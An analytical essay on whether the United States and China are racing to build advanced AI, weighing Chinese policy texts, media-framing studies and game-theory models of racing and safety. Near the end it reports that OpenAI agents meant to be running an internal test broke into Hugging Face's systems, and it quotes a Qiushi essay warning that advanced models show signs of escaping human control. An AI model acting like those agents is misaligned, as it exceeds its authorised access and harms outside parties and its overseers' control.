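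A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", when investment was heavy and there was very little regulation. In 2017, Chinese companies attracted 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI. The government later cracked down on its technology companies. In August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, it began requiring security reviews for chatbots offered to the public. It would probably not have done that if it had put winning a race above everything else.

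### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case against the view that China is in a superintelligence race. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story that China is in such a race, and intends to turn victory into lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This makes a claim about China and another about who tells the story, and the evidence for each is different.

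In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave their reasons for doubting that China is racing to build AGI. They wrote that most of the influential advisers on Chinese policy do not expect AGI soon and see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and they want companies to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

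Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds evidence from official documents. China's AI+ Initiative, its main programme for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its targets, published in August 2025, are for adoption, with AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a decisive event less strongly than the English term does.

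How the Chinese government uses its computers is better evidence than its official wording, which can mislead. A state with few advanced chips that wanted to build AGI as fast as possible would take the chips from its companies and put them in one place. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do this. Such a move would be hard to conceal, because Alibaba, Tencent and other companies would lose computers they need to serve their customers.

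Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. These examples show that American executives found it useful to describe a race with China, which is consistent with their later submissions to the White House. They are not evidence about China, because a self-serving claim can still be true.

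Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also applies to only some of the American documents. He is responding to later writers, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission that asked for a Manhattan Project in 2024, and not to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote about narrow systems. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he accepts that it is "plausible" that the leading developer could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he denies that China is acting on that belief.

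### Military plans, money, company goals and secrecy

China's armed forces want AI. The government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up command and direct swarms of drones. This is good evidence of competition in military AI, which even critics of the term "arms race" accept. But a drone swarm needs software that does a particular job reliably, so an army can want drone swarms without seeking superintelligence.

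State funding is large but scattered. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years to companies in the AI supply chain, which includes robotics as well as chips and models. That is roughly $28 billion a year, much of it in loans. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than ten times that annual amount in 2025. Other Chinese state funds and local governments also contribute, and nobody outside the country has a reliable total, but nothing published so far resembles a crash programme.

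The stated goals of Chinese companies are a more serious problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they count Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

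Transformer replies that Chinese companies spend far less than they would need to. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison is a little unfair because Zhipu is small, but Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI, and this three-year total is still less than any of the four big American companies spends in one year. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will achieve it and thinks a machine must learn by acting in the physical world.

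Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies". That was too strong, given what Alibaba had already announced. But correcting it helps the American argument only a little, because the American government has not built an AGI project either. It has also gone back to selling China fairly advanced chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Both countries are racing if company efforts count, though China has less money and fewer chips, but neither is racing yet if a race requires a government to direct the effort.

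In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. This description is reasonable, but it leaves open whether Beijing and Washington have the same goal.

The argument that China is racing in secret is the hardest to settle with evidence. Abiri points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. Early in 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. A government might do this to protect a secret programme, or only to keep them from being questioned or hired.

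Large secret programmes tend to leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Leading Chinese AI developers, by contrast, publish their methods and give away their models. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. If Chinese laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, or their best researchers disappeared from conferences, that would be a good reason to reconsider whether China has a large secret programme.

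### The essay in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). In a sentence that drew attention abroad, Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

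Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs. The same post notes that some readers take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

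The sentence weakens one part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, the idea that Chinese officials find superintelligence too remote to worry about. If a party journal can print this, that idea is out of date. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about. A pessimist could add that leaders who come to believe in an intelligence explosion have a reason to try to reach it first.

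But Qing Yuan presents superintelligence as a danger that no country can handle alone, and gives much more space to faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, and also complains of unilateral export controls by "individual countries", a phrase Chinese officials usually use to mean the United States.

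The proposals are cautious. 求是网, the journal's website, reprinted them eleven days later in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). The author wants red lines that nobody may cross and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for companies to experiment. Countries should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The author does not call for a slowdown. Much of this suits Beijing, which wants the chip controls lifted and has just seen a World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai, so the essay deserves the same suspicion as an American company's letter to the White House. Even so, it is odd material for a government said to be preparing its public for a race to superintelligence.

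### Who talks about a race

Two studies have also tried to count descriptions of AI as a race. For the first, CSET, the Georgetown University centre where several of the officials behind the chip controls had worked, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for descriptions of AI as a race between two or more actors and sorted them by purpose. Most writers used the idea to explain events, while a growing share used it to urge a change or criticised it. The Americans who most often used it to urge a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon, and the foreigners came from the French and Russian governments. China's absence from that list fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but three English-language outlets probably quote few Chinese officials.

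In the second, much larger study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted the competition frame wherever AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "battle". They compared it with three other frames: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

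Competition was the most common of the four frames, with 1,702 occurrences, against 688 for the next, the world without work. But it appeared in only about 1.4 per cent of the articles on AI, and more than 95 per cent used none of the four. The researchers counted 728 uses of the competition frame in 2020, nearly half of the nine-year total, yet its share of AI articles that year was 1.3 per cent, so talk of a race had grown mainly because newspapers were writing far more about AI.

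The competition frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, two years before China published its plan. An open letter of July 2015, in which thousands of researchers warned against an "AI arms race" in autonomous weapons, is a more likely cause than Robert Work's description of AI at the time as a way to compete with great powers. The search would have counted reports of the letter as competition, although its signatories wanted to prevent a race. The search also counted rivalry between companies. About 30 per cent of the uses came from three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, where "AI battle" more likely refers to competition for customers than to conflict between countries.

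These studies stop before ChatGPT and cover no Chinese texts. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) addresses both gaps on a smaller scale. It compares what American officials, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and users of the discussion sites Reddit (American) and Zhihu (Chinese) wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1.

The four groups disagreed most clearly about the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers and that DeepSeek had used for training.

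- American officials treated the chip as a chokepoint that leaked. A Chinese laboratory had done well with a weakened product, so the controls had to become stricter.
- Xinhua's writers treated it as a blockade that had failed. Sanctions, they argued, only forced Chinese companies to innovate.
- Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.
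- Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". In their account, governments use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. They are right that people used DeepSeek to support opposite conclusions, which is a good reason not to treat it as proof of either. But their wider conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a contest can be real even if people describe it in self-serving ways, and the companies that make the models do try to outdo each other.

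Their study also helps show the limits of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. Xinhua, China's state news agency, used the language of a race when it celebrated R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere and put China in front, with the United States following. In *China's AI Gambit*, the Chinese robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan proposes a plan for Chinese dominance through open-source AI, modelled on the way the spread of internet protocols gave the United States global influence. Chinese writers therefore do describe AI as a contest over markets, standards and national pride, but a contest to reach superintelligence first is much harder to find in their work.

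### How the commission's evidence has held up

The commissioners cited a forecast that Chinese authors would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10 per cent of research papers in 2020. That part of the forecast was right, though it may have happened a year early. The newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier counted more Chinese than American papers in this group from 2019, and about 70 per cent more by 2021.

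The forecast that China would lead in the top 1 per cent of papers by 2025 is harder to judge, because papers from that year have had little time to collect citations. Stanford University's AI Index counts a smaller group, the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. American institutions contributed to 50 of those from 2023, down from 64 in 2021, and Chinese institutions to 34, almost unchanged from 2021. But researchers published more than 240,000 AI papers in 2023, so the top 1 per cent would be about 2,400 papers, and China could lead among those while trailing in the top 100.

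The trend the commissioners pointed to in total research spending has continued. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which adjusts for the lower cost of hiring a scientist in China, put Chinese spending at 96 per cent of the American level in 2023. Chinese spending was growing several times as fast, so it has probably passed American spending by now. At market exchange rates, which matter for buying foreign chips, China still spends about half as much as the United States.

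Total research spending turned out to be a poor guide to AI funding. In 2024, private investors put nearly 12 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. The commissioners had worried about federal research budgets, and Congress mostly ignored their concerns, but American companies raised the money from private investors.

The commissioners' best call was to doubt the common claim in 2018 that China, with its huge population and weak privacy rules, would be to data what Saudi Arabia is to oil. Events have mostly supported them. Developers have since trained language models mostly on text from the public internet, which companies in both countries could collect. R1 learned to reason largely by attempting problems with checkable answers, which requires no records of Chinese citizens. Some of the most useful training data may even be American. OpenAI said in January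 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. Data could matter more in robotics, where Chinese factories produce a lot of it.

General Dunford's warning about the loss of American power projection has proved less accurate. His five-year deadline passed in 2022, and American forces have since operated in Venezuela and Iran. Those operations don't show what would happen near Taiwan, but Dunford's warning was broad, and the commissioners repeated it without narrowing it.

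### The gap in models and computing power

The abilities of each country's best systems matter more than papers and budgets, and here Chinese companies have clearly been catching up. One popular site asks users to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better. According to the AI Index, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site fell from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. These votes measure what people like, though, and most users do not ask questions hard enough to separate the strongest models.

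Zhou (周力, 2026) gives a more recent measurement in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on the state of AI and its governance. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among 189 models, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 from the American company Anthropic. DeepSeek and Zhipu followed with strong models. Zhou concludes that the gap is steadily narrowing.

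The summer's results support that reading, but they rank the models without measuring the gap between them. American companies have released stronger models since July, and the results exclude systems that laboratories keep for internal use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

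How much a seven-month delay matters depends on what kind of technology AI is. If it spreads like electricity, the delay is trivial, and adoption decides who benefits. China may be doing well at adoption. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download their models, which Zhou says cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American models. Zhang (2026) reports in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, written for Xinhua, that Chinese models have overtaken American ones since February in weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many models. But OpenRouter attracts people looking for low prices, and its figures exclude use bought directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as large customers often do.

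But if AI can soon do most of the work of improving itself, a seven-month lead could be decisive, and computing power would matter even more than the quality of today's models. The American lead in computing power is far larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI thought its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reason to keep quiet about machines that contain restricted chips. Even so, China would need a great many hidden computers to close a gap of five to one.

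China's electricity supply could change the balance. Zhou writes that the main limit on AI's growth has moved from chips to electricity, and cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that data centres would use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 447 the year before. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power stations faster. For now its AI companies are mostly short of chips, but if Chinese factories learn to make good ones in large numbers, those companies will have enough electricity to use them.

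### Why the main forecast is hard to score

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States in AI within a decade. That decade ends in 2031, so this could still happen. The United States currently leads by some months in models and by a wide margin in computing power.

The forecast will be hard to score even in 2031, partly because it gives no probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose China does not overtake the United States. If "a reasonable chance" meant 30 per cent, the score is 0.3², or 0.09, which is quite good. If it meant 60 per cent, the score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. The commissioners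 also did not say how they would measure the lead, and China is already ahead in highly cited papers but behind in chips.

A deeper problem is that the commissioners' warning was a conditional forecast. They were estimating how likely China was to take the lead if the government did not act on their advice. Once the government has acted, events can provide evidence only about how likely China is to take the lead with that action in place. If China is still behind in 2031, a supporter can say that the policy worked and a critic can say that the danger was never real, and the result will fit both explanations.

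The government followed only part of the advice, which allows a limited test of it. Congress did not provide most of the research money, the scientists' visas or the education act, and the United States kept its lead anyway. This counts against the claim that it needed those measures to stay ahead, at least within five years, though education takes longer than that to show results. On chips, however, Washington went further than the commissioners had asked. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls have therefore probably slowed China down, but nobody knows by how much, since there is no way to observe how it would have done without them.

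The investment boom that followed ChatGPT may explain more of the American lead than any policy does. The commissioners did not foresee the boom, and no government ordered it.

The commissioners could have made their warning easier to check by giving two probabilities, one if the government restricted chip sales and one if it did not, along with a date and a way to measure the lead. Readers could then have scored the forecast whose condition came true.

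## Whether talk of a race makes AI more dangerous

The commissioners warned Congress about China to make the government move faster. Critics think such warnings are dangerous even when they are accurate. An early paper making this argument was *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Cave, a Cambridge philosopher, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who later argued that China is not racing to superintelligence. The paper treats an actual race and the habit of describing AI as a race as separate sources of risk. Describing AI as a race creates one if enough developers and governments act on the description. Developers who think they are racing may cut corners on safety and governance, and governments that think so may stop looking for ways to cooperate and come closer to conflict.

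Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race makes a real competition worse. When they wrote, in late 2017, companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just published its AI plan, and they accepted that race talk partly reflected these changes. Their claim is hard to test, because people talk most about a race when the competition is getting fiercer.

Other writers have put more weight on the idea that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. Paul Scharre argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the story of an AI arms race creates significant new risks. Contributors to an anthology published in June by Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), including the nuclear historian Lawrence Freedman, warned that the framing's power to bring about what it describes matters more than its accuracy. Liu and Widder similarly claim that governments cite the results of race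 talk as proof of the race. But repeating a prophecy is not enough to fulfil it, and a simple game shows when this one could come true.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back on AI or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each number is the value of an outcome to the state that is choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
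| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than one half.

If officials put the chance that the rival will hold back at 0.6, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so they hold back. If speeches and reports about a determined rival then persuade them that the chance is only 0.4, holding back falls to 2.2 and racing to 2.4, so they race, although the rival has done nothing new. The rival sees this and has good reason to race too. Both states end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and each can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right. Similarly, the false missile gap helped produce an American build-up that gave the Soviet Union a real reason to respond.

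This is an assurance game, the kind the commissioners described when they proposed promises about nuclear launches. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, one more than holding back, whatever the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Even officials who feel certain that the rival will hold back do better by racing, because they get 5 instead of 4. Changing how politicians talk about the rival would then make no difference, so critics who call for it are wasting their time. Only changing the payoffs would help, for example through an agreement with inspections and penalties.

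The dispute over race talk therefore depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the others permanently, the payoff for racing alone may well be 5. It is lower if rivals catch up within months, and lower still if a hurried developer is likely to lose control of its own system. The commission claimed a lasting first-mover advantage on little evidence, and China's recent progress in AI models counts against the claim, though automated AI research could still make it true.

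Talk of a race can also matter by changing what leaders believe the payoffs are, since they act on those beliefs. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a claim about the size of the prize, not about China's intentions. A president with this belief will race even if the true payoff is 3. Critics who object to this kind of talk, though, have to show that it is false as well as harmful.

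*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the only stable outcome among those in which firms respond solely to the current position is that both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but keeping roughly level with safety research, which the paper calls pacing, is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. This middle range resembles the assurance game, because each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

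Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms grow by 20 per cent a year if both race, and safety research moves at half the racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research then lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year. Together, the firms do better by slowing down if racing would carry a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. That threshold is high because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else. They think their results may apply to the United States and China too, and a government has more reason than a firm to count that harm.

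### A race to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the commission. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

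In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's safe success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that value is more than 1.

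Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
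| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams raises it in every case in the table, although at higher values of μ extra teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about who is ahead.

In this model, talk of a race could increase danger by raising enmity. When the commission's co-chairs described a contest between authoritarianism and democracy, they gave readers a reason to see a Chinese success as a catastrophe, which is what an enmity of 1 means. But Armstrong and colleagues took enmity as given, so their model cannot show whether speeches raise it, or by how much. The model also assumes that each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. In practice, some safety work improves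 a product, because customers do not want software that deceives them or deletes their files.

The result about information also depends on each team choosing its safety level once, with no chance to respond to the others later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, and the danger comes from secrecy. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a tacit truce. American and Chinese companies release new models every few months and study each other's closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better today. An intelligence explosion that was over within weeks would look more like the single choice in the first model.

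### China as an argument against safety rules

The most direct evidence for the charge comes from politics. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and also warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Abiri uses such cases, along with the companies' lobbying, to describe what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win.

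In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri sets aside whether "arms race" is the right term and argues that the sacrifice would pay off only if three things were true.

- The lead that a country gains by dropping its rules has to last. Abiri answers that Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months. Supporters of deregulation can turn this around, though, and say that a country with a lead of a few months cannot afford any delay.
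- The rules have to slow developers down substantially. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Factories are a loose comparison for AI laboratories, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a direct estimate. It puts the cost of the safety rules under discussion at 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of training a model. If American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times as big.
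- The extra speed has to make the country safer on balance. Abiri argues that it would do the opposite, because AI that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon endangers Americans whichever country built it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models before release reduce that danger, and neither depends on being ahead.

Abiri's third point is the strongest, and one can accept it without denying the rivalry with China. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, adds that framing AI as a race leads officials to skip the cost-benefit analysis they would do for any other technology.

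These examples show that politicians and companies use China to argue against safety rules, but not how often the argument works. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state rules, though the Trump administration later pursued much the same aim by executive order. Companies also had many reasons to oppose regulation before anyone talked about an AI race, and would probably have found another argument.

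Researchers could isolate the effect of race language by telling one group that AI development is a race and another that it is a shared problem, then asking both about safety rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a related question with 338 participants. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

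The results did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe choices. When they looked at the data again, they found that players responded mostly to each other. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less certain and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

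The first of these findings fits the assurance game well, because people copied what they saw. But it came from a search after the planned tests had failed, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Every pair played the same race, so the experiment did not test whether talk of a race would have made them behave worse.

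The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed, which suggests that a race can outlast its cause. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that physicists were still discussing the potential for catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. By then, however, the war with Japan had given the government another reason to continue.

### Rivals who cooperated anyway

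Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that talk of a race blocks cooperation has less support in the historical record. At the height of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union described each other as mortal threats and built thousands of nuclear weapons, but they also worked together to eradicate smallpox. Soviet health officials proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine, and Americans provided money and expertise. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

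Smallpox was an easy subject for cooperation because neither side gave up a military advantage by vaccinating people. Slowing AI development would require the United States and China to give up some of the advantage they are competing for. Even so, the evidence from 2026 on whether they can cooperate is mixed. Less than two weeks after Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Brookings (2026) reports that all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July for the first session of a global dialogue on AI governance, but that the summer's summits also revealed a widening divide between the United States and China.

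Leaders who describe AI as a race can still talk to each other. Race language more plausibly affects what they can agree to. A president who has promised voters victory can accept a hotline with China without embarrassment, but would find it much harder to accept a limit on American AI models.

### The case for staying ahead

People who defend the race framing usually accept that racing is dangerous but think falling behind is worse. Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", because whoever leads will shape the rules that govern the technology. It fears that China's government would use a lead to extend its repression and its power over other countries.

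The two-state game can represent this fear. In the original game, a state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 1, only a little worse than the 2 for a race. If being left behind would instead be a disaster, worth −4, holding back is the better choice only when the state is at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint, so it remains an assurance game, but kinder language will rarely produce that much confidence, and the states would need inspections. A reader who thinks Chinese dominance would be catastrophic can therefore agree with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh about the mechanism and still think that race talk has little effect on the outcome.

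A second argument is that a country with a comfortable lead could stop to test its systems for safety without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", nothing would stop either from pushing ahead, because AI had so much economic and military value. Chip controls, which Amodei supports, would preserve that lead.

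Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. But the model assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. American policy since 2022 has aimed for as large a lead as possible, and a government with that aim never has any lead to spare for safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If China responded by taking more risks, the lead would make Chinese AI more dangerous even as it made American AI safer.

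In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable. The period before AGI may be the most dangerous, because no government can tell how close its rival is, and faster development would shorten that period. The argument depends on governments having a clearer view of their positions once AGI arrives. If progress simply continues into superintelligence, they will be just as unsure about the next stage.

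Rivalry can also produce safety standards. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the modern analysis of technological risk while the United States was in a nuclear arms race. He proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, about the same as the ordinary risks that people accept. Starr also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave elected officials to decide which ones to accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use this history to criticise AI companies, which they say invoke a race with China to escape standards that the Cold War produced. Their criticism of the companies has merit, but the same history is evidence against the idea that rivalry always lowers standards, since Starr worked during a much more frightening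 race.

The Soviet side of the Cold War is less encouraging. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Starr's methods took hold in a civilian industry with regulators, courts and a press that could report accidents, whereas the Soviet laboratory was secret. A programme's openness may matter more to its safety than whether it has a rival. This gives the critics some support, because talk of a race is often used to argue for secrecy.

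Companies can even compete to be safer. Anthropic's chief executive calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He is describing his own firm's strategy, so he has good reason to view it favorably. The approach also relies on firms recruiting from the same pool of people, which American and Chinese laboratories mostly do not do.

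### The dispute over pacing

In 2026 these arguments spread from journals to a public fight over whether to slow AI down. That summer, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed it by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

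In an open letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories say that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They treat China as another party that would need to be inside an agreement. They too describe a race, but they do so to argue for a way out of it, so describing competition does not have to make it worse.

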